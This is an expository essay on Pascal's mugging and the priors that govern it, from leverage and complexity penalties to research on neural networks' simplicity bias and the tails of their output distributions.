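Hanson's penalty applies to the number of people whose fate depends on one person. *Pascal's Muggle* develops a counting argument for it, which starts from the fact that few people can be in such a position. Suppose that an outcome counts as somebody's sole responsibility only if at most ten people's decisions led to it, and that at most ten decisions of that size settle anyone's fate. Then a person picked at random has at most a 100/N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of N people. A universe could contain 3^^^3 people, but they couldn't all be solely responsible for the fate of 3^^^3 others.

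By itself, this penalty makes the mugger's offer too attractive, because if the credence is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life on average. Yudkowsky's character offers a penny for 3^^^3/500 lives instead. The smaller promise is 500 times as credible, so the penny also buys one expected life. Every possible payoff contributes one expected life in the same way, so the total over all payoffs is infinite.

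Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, which gives a hypothesis with description length l and N people at stake a credence of about 2^(−l)/N. Each hypothesis then contributes at most 2^(−l) lives to the expected value, and these contributions sum to at most 1. This is the same calculation as for the speed prior, with the number of people in place of the number of steps.

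A penalty based on the number of people also has a similar gap. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that it doesn't apply if the mugger threatens a single person with suffering of intensity 3^^^3. Penalising utility itself would close the gap, but the counting argument doesn't justify doing that. Such a penalty would also make beliefs depend on values, so two people with the same evidence could disagree about the facts because they cared about different things.

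### Gwern's case for a linear prior

The writer Gwern defends a penalty on the reward itself in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. If credence falls more slowly than the reward rises, a mugger can win by promising a large enough reward. Gwern argues that if credence falls faster, the mugger can win by dividing a large offer into many small ones, since each small promise is much more believable. He concludes that credence should fall exactly as fast as the reward rises, because then it makes no difference how the mugger divides the offer.

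The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose the reasoner gives a promise of one life a credence of one in a million and values five dollars at a thousandth of a life, as before. At α = 1, a promise of a million lives is worth a millionth of a life, so the reasoner refuses to pay. If the mugger instead makes a million separate offers of one life, each for a millionth of five dollars, the reasoner accepts them all, because each offer is worth a millionth of a life and its price is equivalent to a billionth. Together the offers are worth one life, a million times as much as the undivided offer. Yudkowsky's haggling character exploits the same feature from the other side.

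If credence depends on the reward *per dollar*, which may be what Gwern has in mind, dividing an offer makes no difference at any α, so the argument against steeper priors fails. A reasoner could also treat the million small offers as one large one. The threat of ever larger offers is a good reason to reject an α below 1, but dividing offers doesn't show that α should be exactly 1.

Gwern adds that a reasoner with a linear prior would learn from broken promises and so lose only a limited amount. That helps against a mugger who returns, though a reasoner with a different α could also learn from broken promises.

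He also looks for a deeper justification in Kolmogorov complexity. The number 3^^^^3 has a short description in our notation but a very long one in other languages, and he suggests that its average complexity over all languages might equal its size. There is no accepted way to take such an average, and switching between any two universal languages changes complexity by at most a constant. Even if the suggestion were right, a complexity of N bits would mean a credence of 2^(−N), which falls much faster than 1/N.

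### Evidence that can't arrive

Yudkowsky himself raises the main objection to an α of 1 or more. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives, and the listener gives his claim a credence of one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky and shows himself at a console beyond it. The listener is impressed but remains certain that a googolplex lives are not at stake.

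To reach even odds, she would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he isn't, which is about 3.3 × 10^100 bits. Yudkowsky supposes that a person takes in a megabit per second for a century, or about 3 × 10^15 bits, and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. Each bit can then favour a hypothesis by at most about a trillion to one, and the whole century by at most about 10^(4 × 10^16) to one. Yudkowsky allows more, 10^(10^26) to one, but even that would change the exponent of her credence by only one part in 10^74. At the lower of these two rates, collecting enough evidence would take about 3 × 10^85 years, and long before then it would be more likely that her brain had malfunctioned.

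The problem also arises without a mugger. In Yudkowsky's second example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of observations. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Since people alive today could prevent that future by destroying themselves, under the penalty her colleague must reject the equations, however well they fit.

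The penalty causes no such trouble when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky estimates that the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived would have a prior probability of about 10^(−68) of being responsible for it. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which the eyes can send to the brain in less than a millisecond. Almost nobody in such a universe would see what people on Earth see, so looking around a room is strong evidence of being on Earth. The same reply applies to Gwern's worry that the penalty would make humanity's chance of influencing global warming something like one in a trillion. Overcoming those odds takes about 40 bits, which ordinary evidence about the climate and the date can supply.

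### Replies to the objection

A reasoner can act on evidence far too weak to convince it. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest. The listener's credence in his claim rises from 1/3^^^3 to a billion divided by 3^^^3, so paying him now saves about a billion lives in expectation. She hands over five dollars while still believing he is almost certainly lying, and she would do the same if he had said 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than ignoring the sky but is uneasy about the state of mind it requires.

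With the complexity penalty added, evidence of a billion to one may not be enough. If the story takes 400 bits to describe, the evidence has to supply about 390 bits before the offer is worth five dollars. That is demanding, but the senses can carry that much, unlike a googol bits.

Another reply is that the listener is right to remain unconvinced. In a universe with a googolplex people, some will hallucinate a torn sky and a stranger at a console, and they may far outnumber the people who really control a googolplex lives. On this view, the penalty is a consistency requirement that a person's experiences be at least as rare as the power she believes she has. This reply works best for beliefs about one's own position. The physicist's colleague could accept the equations but doubt that he lives at the start of the future they describe. The reply also assumes a finite universe, since an infinite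 one could contain infinitely many people in positions of enormous power.

Yudkowsky's preferred reply abandons strict Bayesian updating. Suppose a reasoner with limited computing power gives something a probability of 10^(−100) and then sees ten-billion-to-one evidence for it. Yudkowsky thinks the reasoner should suspect a mistake in its original estimate instead of settling on 10^(−90). It has to actually see the evidence, because otherwise the mugger could win by asking it to imagine some. This matches what a sensible person would do, but Yudkowsky admits the rule isn't fully specified. That gap matters because a reasoner that has thrown out its 1/N credence needs some other reason not to pay more when the mugger names a larger number.

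The LessWrong post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the leverage penalty a crude hack and does not lower the probability to offset the payoff. It puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth far above five in a googolplex, but still argues for refusing because a policy of paying attracts liars, just as paying robbers who have guns encourages robbers to carry them. Once the stranger has opened the sky, the post supports paying, since nobody with such powers needs to lie for five dollars.

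One commenter objected that attracting liars does harm in the ordinary world, and that a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any such harm. The author answered that the policy also affects similar decisions in other worlds, including the mugger's. That might make the stakes on the other side equally large, but the reply doesn't show that they balance.

### Telling the priors apart

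The table gives the rate of decline for each prior, assuming utility is proportional to N. "Typical" payoffs are numbers that have no short description and that nobody has mentioned. The column for short descriptions applies to any number the mugger has named.

| Prior | α, short descriptions | α, typical payoffs | Sum over all payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior, 2^(−l) | about 0 | about 1 | infinite |
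| Speed prior, 2^(−l)/t, if a payoff of N takes N steps | 1 | about 2 | finite |
| Original speed prior, 2^(−2l)/t, same payoffs | 1 | about 3 | finite |
| Speed prior, 2^(−l)/t, if the payoff is only written down | about 0 | about 1 | infinite |
| Leverage penalty or linear prior alone, 1/N | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Leverage and complexity penalties, 2^(−l)/N | 1 | about 2 | finite |

When α is about 2, the sum is finite because the weights 2^(−l) have a finite total, so credence in typical payoffs falls slightly faster than 1/N².

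Refusing to pay is weak evidence about a reasoner's prior, since bounded utility or a policy against rewarding muggers could also explain it. A better test is to ask for its credence in the same story with different numbers of lives. If credence is inversely proportional to the payoff (α = 1), it falls by a factor of a million between a thousand lives and a billion, while under the universal prior it falls only by a factor of two for each of the few extra bits needed to describe the larger number. Even a clear result would apply only to the range tested, because a credence that fell steadily up to a billion could level off before 3^^^3.

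Complexity penalties should show up when nobody has named the payoff. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a number, and the reasoner has to judge whether it is more likely to be exactly 10^30 or one particular random-looking number of about the same size. A prior with a complexity penalty makes 10^30 vastly more likely, while the leverage penalty alone makes the two about equally likely.

Speed and leverage penalties differ on claims that require a lot of computation but give nobody any power. A reasoner with a speed prior should doubt a report of 10^100 distant, uninhabited galaxies, but the leverage penalty gives no reason to doubt it. The penalties also differ if the reasoner already accepts that a googolplex people exist and a stranger claims to control their fate. Every hypothesis under consideration then includes the computation needed to simulate those people, so the speed prior adds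 almost no further penalty, while the leverage penalty still divides the probability of the stranger's claim by a googolplex.

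## The prior over functions in a neural network

People wrote down a formula for every prior discussed so far. To find a neural network's prior over functions, one instead has to draw the parameters at random many times and count how often each function comes up. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), define it as

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] p(Θ) dΘ,

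where Θ is the full list of parameters, p(Θ) is the probability density of drawing them, and 1[N(Θ) = f] equals 1 if the network expresses the function f with those parameters and 0 if it doesn't. P(f) is therefore the share of parameter space that produces f, weighted by how often the draw lands there.

### Why random parameters favour some functions

Even a single artificial neuron shows how uneven these shares can be. Suppose it has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if b + ux + vy is above zero and 0 otherwise. The parameters b, u and v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

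An even spread over the 16 possible functions of two bits would give each about 6%. But the neuron outputs 0 for every input in 13 out of 48 draws (27%), and outputs 1 for every input equally often. It computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, in one draw out of 48 (2%). It never computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ.

The constant functions are common because the four sums that determine the neuron's output (b, b + u, b + v and b + u + v) share terms, so they often have the same sign. AND is less common because it requires u and v to be too small to outweigh a negative b separately but large enough to outweigh it together. The neuron can't compute XOR, because u and v would each have to outweigh a negative b separately but not together.

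Deep networks can express XOR and far more complicated functions, but an enormous number of parameter settings can still produce one function while very few produce another.

### A ceiling for complex functions

In many networks, the functions with the largest shares have short descriptions. The simplicity-bias bound expresses this as

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the ceiling on a function's probability by a factor of about a thousand.

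Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis proposed the bound in 2018 as a practical analogue of Levin's coding theorem. They applied it to many kinds of input-output map, such as the map from a random RNA sequence to the shape it folds into. The same year, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that neural networks computing functions of bits also follow the bound, for several ways of randomly choosing the parameters.

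A counting argument explains why such a ceiling exists. At most a thousand functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. A program could work out every function's probability, list the functions from most to least probable, and print the one at a given place in the list. About ten bits are enough to specify one of the first thousand places. Any function with a probability of at least 1/1,000 therefore has a complexity of at most about ten bits plus the length of the program, and the program is short if the network's design is easy to describe. (The argument assumes that each parameter takes finitely many values, as it does on a real computer.)

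The argument doesn't work in reverse. A function with a very short description could be at the bottom of the list, or missing from it, as XOR is in the single-neuron example.

The upper bound is also uninformative for some maps, even very simple ones. In *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) studied the logistic map, a one-line equation that can produce either regular or chaotic sequences. When they drew its main parameter at random between 0 and 4, the resulting 25-bit strings followed the bound closely. When they fixed the parameter at 4, where almost every sequence is chaotic, the strings were all roughly equally likely, so the map showed no simplicity bias.

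### Seven bits, ten layers

Mingard and colleagues used a similar transition to chaos to raise and lower a network's simplicity bias. Earlier studies had found the bias but couldn't vary it much, so some other property might have explained why the networks learned well.

Their main experiments use functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits specifies it completely. This gives 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The networks had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express all of them. The researchers sampled each network's parameters 100 million times and estimated the complexity of the resulting functions with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns in a string.

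Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation, or spread, from 1 to 8. The units applied tanh, an S-shaped function. With a large spread, small differences between inputs to a deep tanh network grow from layer to layer, until the outputs for similar inputs are almost unrelated. In their *Supplementary Information*, they show that in the limit of infinite width, depth and spread, all functions are equally likely, so the simplicity bias disappears. The spread makes little difference in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The prior of these networks is close to that of tanh networks with a spread of 1.

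At spread 1, every level of complexity has nearly the same total probability, because each extra bit halves the probability of an individual function but doubles the number of functions. If a 10-bit function has probability p, the roughly 1,000 functions of that complexity have a total probability of about 1,000p. A 30-bit function is about a million times less likely, but there are about a billion of them, so their total is also about 1,000p.

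The measured probabilities also follow Zipf's law, the pattern found in word frequencies. When the functions are ranked from most to least probable, the rth function has a probability of about 1/(89r). If this holds at every rank, the functions ranked 1,000 to 2,000 have a combined probability of about 1/128, and so do those ranked one billion to two billion.

A hundred million draws can test only the most probable functions in this ranking. Under Zipf's law, only about a million functions have a probability above 10^−8, and together they account for about a sixth of the total probability. For rarer functions, the researchers estimated the average probability at each level of complexity by dividing the total probability at that level by the number of functions there. Such an average can hide enormous differences between individual functions.

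At spread 8, each simple function is still much more probable than each complex one, but there are so few simple functions that nearly every draw gives a complex one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average probability is 2^(−128), so each of the simplest functions has a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14). The factor of 10^25 is about 2^83, while the number of functions grows by a factor of about 2^128 across the full range of complexity.

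The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given training set of this size perfectly. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance, on average, on the other 64 inputs.

Networks with an initial spread of 1 did much better than that on simple target functions, and they usually settled on a function simpler than the target. Networks with a spread of 8 made many more errors on simple targets and usually settled on functions that were too complex. Both did badly on very complex targets. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained larger networks on standard image datasets, though those networks were too big to calculate the probabilities the same way.

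### Gradient descent and Bayes' rule

These priors describe networks before training, and they would be of little interest if training overrode them. To check, one can compare trained networks with what Bayes' rule predicts. If a network has to get every training example right, Bayes' rule eliminates the functions that make a mistake and scales up the rest:

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

where S is the training set and P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit it. In principle, one could sample from this distribution by drawing random parameters until the network happened to fit the data, but that would usually take far too long. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each chosen to reduce the error on a few examples.

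Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared gradient descent with Bayesian inference in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using several network designs and datasets, including images and film reviews. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. To a first approximation, gradient descent arrived at each function as often as Bayes' rule predicted.

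For the seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by combining the prior with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. They measured the gap between prediction and result with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.27 at one spread and 0.28 at the other. By comparison, the divergence between trained networks that started at spread 1 and those that started at spread 8 was 2.26.

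The match is close but not exact. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee asked for a statistical test showing no significant difference between the predicted and actual distributions. In the published tests, the averages of the two distributions very probably differed in all but two comparisons. Some of the difference may come from approximations in the prediction rather than from gradient descent.

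The more serious limitation for Pascal's mugging is that these comparisons depend almost entirely on common functions. Training could change one function's probability from 10^(−100) to 10^(−50) or to 10^(−200), and no histogram of trained networks would show it. Either change could determine whether a claim with an enormous payoff dominates a decision.

### The mugger needs a floor

The universal prior bounds credence from both above and below, and the mugger and de Blanc's proof both rely on the lower bound. The simplicity-bias bound for neural networks is only an upper bound.

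If a network's prior covers claims like the 400-bit one from earlier and follows the bound with a = 1 and b = 0, that claim's probability is at most about 4 × 10^(−121). This upper limit is far too high to offset a promise of 3^^^3 lives. But it doesn't imply that the network is vulnerable, because the actual probability could be one in 3^^^3, or zero. The experiments are compatible with either value.

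Mingard and colleagues see a resemblance to Solomonoff's method, since both kinds of prior include every hypothesis in principle and give exponentially more weight to simple ones. They add that networks are computable and so can't reproduce the universal prior. The 2023 preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, had left open whether the connections are "superficial or profound". For the mugging, the resemblance is superficial unless networks also have a floor on prior probability.

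### Simple outputs that almost never appear

A universal computer guarantees each output a minimum probability because it accepts any program, including the shortest one for that output. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, point out that this guarantee doesn't carry over to less powerful maps. Such a map may be unable to produce a particular simple output efficiently, or at all.

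They examined four maps and found many simple outputs far below the ceiling in each. For one map, they turned economic time series from the World Bank into strings of 16 bits, with a 1 wherever the value was above the series' average. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, though both have the same estimated complexity. Steady growth produces the common pattern, while the rare one requires a sudden collapse and recovery.

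Too little sampling doesn't explain such cases, because they also occur in maps for which researchers have tried every possible input. Patterns missed by the complexity measure don't explain them either, because a missed pattern would make a simple output look complex, and the output would appear above the ceiling rather than below it.

Neural networks can also give a simple function much less probability than its simplicity would suggest. In their supplement, Mingard and colleagues discuss two functions of five bits that both have very short descriptions. One copies the fourth bit, so its output is 0011 repeated eight times. The other returns 1 when the last two bits are equal, so its output is 1001 repeated eight times. The second function never appeared in 100 million draws at spread 1. It could still be more probable than average, because there are about four billion functions of five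 bits.

Networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs also generalised less well on this function than on the one that copies a bit. But networks with seven input bits and 100 training examples learned the comparison well. A low prior probability makes a function harder to learn, but enough data can make up for it.

Alaskandarani and Dingle also tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. When they picked outputs in proportion to their probability, the simpler one was more probable 78% to 82% of the time, depending on the map. When they picked from all observed outputs with equal probability, accuracy was between 63% and 80%. The 63% came from the only map they had sampled thoroughly, and they expect the other figures to be somewhat too high.

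Complexity works better in the first test because simple but improbable outputs rarely come up. Dingle, Valle-Pérez and Louis showed earlier that all the outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ). For outputs 20 bits or more below it, that is about two in a million, up to a constant factor. A forecaster can usually ignore these outputs, since ordinary predictions are almost the same whether the mugger's story is near the ceiling or a billion bits below it. An agent that maximises expected utility can't ignore them.

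A computable map can have a floor on the probability of simple outputs. For example, one could build a map that gives each output exactly the probability suggested by its Lempel-Ziv complexity. But Alaskandarani and Dingle argue that, without a specific reason to expect a floor, one should assume that some simple outputs are very improbable.

### A finite list of hypotheses

The Boolean experiments also differ from the universal prior because they involve only finitely many functions. Every expected utility would therefore be finite, as with the prior that ignores programs longer than 1,000 bits, but a single offer could still dominate.

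A string of 128 bits can encode 16 characters of text, the length of "Pay or 3^^^3 die", so one of the functions in the experiment spells out that threat if someone reads its outputs as text.

The network has about 15,000 parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are about 2^480,000 possible settings, and if every setting is equally likely, any function that at least one setting produces has a probability of at least about 2^(−480,000). Multiplying 3^^^3 by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^3. If no setting produces this function, its probability is zero.

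This floor comes from the size of the network rather than a preference for simplicity, so it is the same for simple and complex functions. It applies only to functions the network can express. Drawing the parameters from a bell curve would lower it, since extreme settings would be less likely.

In peer review, one referee objected to the size of the experiment, complaining that "nobody uses such structure empirically". The authors replied that larger networks, including infinitely wide ones, give very similar results, and that 2^128 functions is plenty for studying why networks don't overfit. That is a good answer about overfitting, but the mugging depends more on the range of hypotheses than on the width of the network, and widening the network doesn't add any functions of seven bits.

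### What the experiments mean by "simple"

K is uncomputable, so all of these experiments use a substitute. The Lempel-Ziv estimate is the number of new patterns found when reading a string, averaged over the left-to-right and right-to-left readings, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A string of 128 zeros scores 7. Mingard and colleagues observed scores as high as 179, although listing the bits of such a string takes only about 128 bits. They acknowledge that the measure stretches the top of the scale.

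A more important difference is that compression can miss structure that a program could exploit. Dingle and colleagues give the example of the digits of π, which a short program can compute but which look random to a standard compressor. The digits of 3^^^3 would probably look random too, though there are too many to write out.

According to Mingard and colleagues, other complexity measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula of a certain type, give similar results for Boolean functions. The LessWrong post *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks* summarises a blog post on this research. In the comments, the blog post's author agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is "not the best measure" here. He explains that they refer to it because of Levin's bound, which seems to hold for several measures of complexity.

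Replacing K with a Lempel-Ziv estimate wouldn't by itself stop a mugger. In binary, a 1 followed by 127 zeros is about 1.7 × 10^38, yet its Lempel-Ziv estimate is 17.5 bits. A prior that guaranteed each string a probability of at least 2^(−estimate) would give this number at least about one chance in 185,000. The choice of measure affects which numbers a mugger should name, but with either measure he needs the prior to guarantee them a minimum probability.

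### Degenerate regions of parameter space

Singular learning theory studies how much of parameter space produces nearly the same predictions, and uses this to describe a network's bias toward certain functions without starting from a measure of complexity. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Why neural networks generalise* compares the best parameter settings of a large network to a ridge instead of a peak, because the parameters can change along the ridge without making the network worse.

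Suppose a model has a single parameter w, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and always predicts w. If the right answer is 0, the model gets within 0.001 of it in one draw out of a thousand. A model that predicts w^3 gets equally close in one draw out of ten, because w only has to be within 0.1 of zero. Its parameter space is degenerate around zero, meaning that w can change considerably there with almost no effect on the prediction.

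The theory measures degeneracy with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. The share of parameter space with an error below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the error is the square of the distance from the right answer, λ is 1/2 for the model that predicts w and 1/6 for the one that predicts w^3. Bayesian learning favours regions of parameter space with a smaller λ, because more of the parameters there give good predictions.

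Both models can express the function "always predict 0", whose Kolmogorov complexity is the same in either case, but one model comes close to it a hundred times as often as the other. Degeneracy therefore depends on how parameters map to functions, and the theory doesn't by itself show that degenerate regions contain functions with short programs.

### From parameter space to program length

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects the two accounts by measuring a region of parameter space in bits. The region contains every setting whose predictions match those of a chosen setting to within a tolerance ε on every possible input. The number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the region's share of parameter space. By a similar count, the function "always predict 0" comes to about 10 bits for the model that predicts w and about 3.3 bits for the model that predicts w^3.

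This number, C, plays the role that program length plays in Solomonoff induction. Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner's total prediction error over N examples is at most

C + Nε + the total error of the chosen setting.

This holds for any setting and any tolerance, even if the later examples differ in kind from the earlier ones. Solomonoff's method has a similar guarantee, with the length of the program that generates the data in place of C.

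Bushnaq then asks whether a network can be swapped for a universal computer with limited time and memory, much as one programming language can be swapped for another. This would require two results. The first is that programs can imitate networks using a fixed number of extra bits. He expects something like this to be true, since a computer with enough time can simulate any network to a chosen precision.

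The other conjecture is that networks can imitate programs with a fixed overhead. Any function with a short program would then occupy at least a substantial share of parameter space. Bushnaq calls this conjecture "likely false" for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network includes families of polynomials and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

### Transformers

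The conjecture is more plausible for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer that uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. Bushnaq originally thought this ability would be enough to prove the conjecture, but as of September 2025 he hadn't found a proof.

But a random draw also sets the parameters that the simulation doesn't use, and these can interfere with it. Preventing this takes extra bits, and his attempts always needed more than one bit of parameter space for each bit of program.

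Alaskandarani and Dingle use an example to show that being able to run any program isn't enough to give a system the universal prior. A desktop computer can run any program that fits in its memory. But if it only runs software that predicts how random RNA sequences fold, its outputs won't include the digits of π with any notable probability, because nobody is feeding it random programs. Similarly, a transformer might be able to simulate a computer when given the right parameters, but almost never do so when initialised randomly.

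Existing experiments on transformers test which kinds of functions they favour but don't establish a floor. In 2022, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues studied transformers using sensitivity, which measures how often changing one input bit changes the output. Mingard and colleagues report that sensitivity agrees well with other measures of complexity for transformers, and that randomly drawn networks tend to express functions with low sensitivity. They also think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases introduced by training, in addition to the simplicity bias at initialisation.

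A floor much weaker than the one Bushnaq hoped to prove could still be enough for a mugger. Suppose each bit of program takes up three bits of parameter space. A 400-bit story would then have a guaranteed probability of about 10^(−361), up to a constant factor, instead of 4 × 10^(−121), and a promise of 3^^^3 lives would easily outweigh the reduction. As with the speed priors, limits on time and memory wouldn't prevent this if the program only has to write the payoff down.

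## How likely very large outputs are under a network's prior

The seven-bit networks can only output 0 or 1, so their priors contain no large payoffs unless someone decodes the outputs as text. Many other networks output a number, such as a price or an expected reward. If that number is the payoff, we can state the mugging problem exactly by asking how fast the probability of an output above x falls as x grows, when the parameters are drawn at random.

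### Why depth makes large outputs likelier

Consider a network with one unit in each layer and an input of 1. Each layer multiplies the number it receives by a random weight from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring smaller factors, one weight exceeds a large x with probability e^(−x²/2). With l layers, the likeliest way to reach x is for every weight to be about x^(1/l), which has a probability of about

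e^(−(l/2) × x^(2/l)).

To output 10,000, a one-layer network needs a weight of 10,000, which has a probability of about 10^(−22,000,000). A four-layer network needs four weights of about 10, which have a joint probability of about 10^(−87).

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues proved in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2019) that the same power of x appears in wider networks with ReLU units. Up to constants, a unit in layer l exceeds x with probability at most e^(−x^(2/l)). The tail (the probability of extreme values) is therefore Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and heavier in each later layer.

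An upper bound alone can't show that large outputs are this likely. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) added a lower bound with the same power of x, for networks of any finite width. Its theorem also allows weights with heavier tails. For example, if the probability of a weight larger than x falls like e^(−x), the power in layer l is 1/l instead of 2/l.

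In their 2019 paper, Vladimirova and colleagues simulated a 100-layer network that narrows from 1,000 units in the first layer to 10 in the last. They fixed one random input with 10,000 features and drew the weights 100,000 times. The first layer's values followed a bell curve, while the hundredth layer's distribution was extremely flat, as the theorem predicts. In that layer x^(2/l) is x^0.02, so doubling x increases it by about 1.4%. But 100,000 draws provide almost no evidence about events rarer than one in 100,000, so the evidence about the far tail comes from the proofs.

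Some common designs remove the effect of depth. A tanh unit's value lies between −1 and 1, so a weighted sum of such units has a Gaussian tail in any layer. The layer normalisation in transformers also limits a layer's values. It divides them by their own spread, so none of 1,000 values can exceed about 32 before any further scaling. If a network normalises its last hidden layer this way and then takes a Gaussian-weighted sum, the output has a Gaussian tail however deep the network is. Vladimirova and colleagues state that normalisation leaves the tail unchanged, which is right if the scale is fixed in advance but not if it is calculated from the values being rescaled.

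### Why width makes them rarer

*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact distribution of a network's output for one fixed input. In any draw of the weights, some ReLU units output zero, and the active ones form a smaller network without ReLUs. The full distribution is a weighted sum of these smaller networks' output distributions, over the possible numbers of active units in each layer. The output is exactly zero when all the units in any one layer are inactive, which happens in about 9% of draws for a network with 99 hidden layers of ten units each.

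They measure the heaviness of the tails by kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian. For a network with L layers, m units in each hidden layer and one output, it is

3 × ((m + 5)/m)^(L−1).

With 50 layers, the kurtosis is about 1.3 billion at width 10, 33 at width 100 and 3.8 at width 1,000. If width and depth both grow without limit but depth divided by width goes to zero, the output becomes Gaussian. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives the same condition. If width and depth grow in proportion, Noci and colleagues find that the moments (the averages of the output's powers) approach those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by a log-normal one, whose logarithm is Gaussian. That distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but all its moments are finite, so the probability of an output larger than x still falls faster than any power of x.

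Widening a network of fixed depth moves the heavy part of the tail further out but doesn't change the power 2/l. Vogel (2024), in *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation*, proved that for any fixed z above zero, the probability that a network of width n gives an output above z√n shrinks exponentially as n increases. This suggests that the distribution looks roughly Gaussian up to about √n times the typical output. At width 10,000, that is 100 standard deviations, where a Gaussian's tail probability is about 10^(−2,174). A mugger can still name a number in the heavy tail beyond that point, even though a forecaster would never notice that tail.

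### Finite expectations

At any fixed depth, the probability of an output above N eventually falls faster than N^(−α) for every α. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) shows that distributions with these tails have finite moments of every order. A utility proportional to the output, or to any fixed power of it, therefore has a finite expectation.

The average output can be finite and still depend almost entirely on very rare outputs. If the probability of an output above x is e^(−x^(2/l)), the average is 1 for l = 2, 120 for l = 10 and about 3 × 10^64 for l = 100. For l = 100, half of all outputs are below about 10^(−8), and the average comes mostly from outputs within a few powers of ten of 10^85, which have a probability of roughly 10^(−22). If a reasoner's credence followed the l = 100 curve, a mugger would gain by raising his offer to about 10^85 but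 lose by raising it further.

Engineers normally scale the weights to prevent such extremes. In Noci and colleagues' setup, giving each weight after the first layer a variance of 2/m, where m is the network's width, keeps the output's variance at 1, so its average absolute value is at most 1. With unscaled weights of variance 1, a 100-layer network of width 1,000 would have an output variance of about 10^267.

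### Utilities that grow faster

Suppose utility is e^x, where x is the output. In layer l, the probability of a large output falls like e^(−x^(2/l)), up to constants. In the first layer, x² grows faster than x, so expected utility is finite. In the second layer, whether it is finite depends on the constants. From the third layer on, x^(2/l) grows more slowly than x, so expected utility is infinite.

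With a tail of e^(−√x), as in the fourth layer, an output above 100 has a probability of about one in 22,000 and a utility of at least 10^43. An output above 10,000 has a probability of about 10^(−43) and a utility of at least 10^4,342. The contributions to expected utility keep growing as outputs get larger, and the lower bound from 2021 guarantees that the true probabilities aren't small enough to prevent this. With a Gaussian tail, as in the first layer, utility has to grow faster for expected utility to diverge, but e^(x³) grows fast enough.

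Under the universal prior, expected utility can diverge even if utility grows extremely slowly. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) considers how large N must be for the numbers above it to have a combined probability below 2^(−n). This threshold grows faster than any computable function of n. It is close to the largest number that an n-bit program can print. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) relates that number to the longest time an n-bit program can run before halting. That time has no computable upper bound, because such a bound could be used to determine which programs never halt, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

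The table compares these thresholds, assuming for the networks that the tail is exactly e^(−x^(2/l)).

| Prior | Probability 2^(−10) | Probability 2^(−100) | Probability 2^(−400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, layer 1 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 17 |
| Network, layer 2 | 6.9 | 69 | 277 |
| Network, layer 10 | 16,000 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Network, layer 100 | about 10^42 | about 10^92 | about 10^122 |
| Universal prior | depends on the computer | depends on the computer | probably above 3^^^3 |

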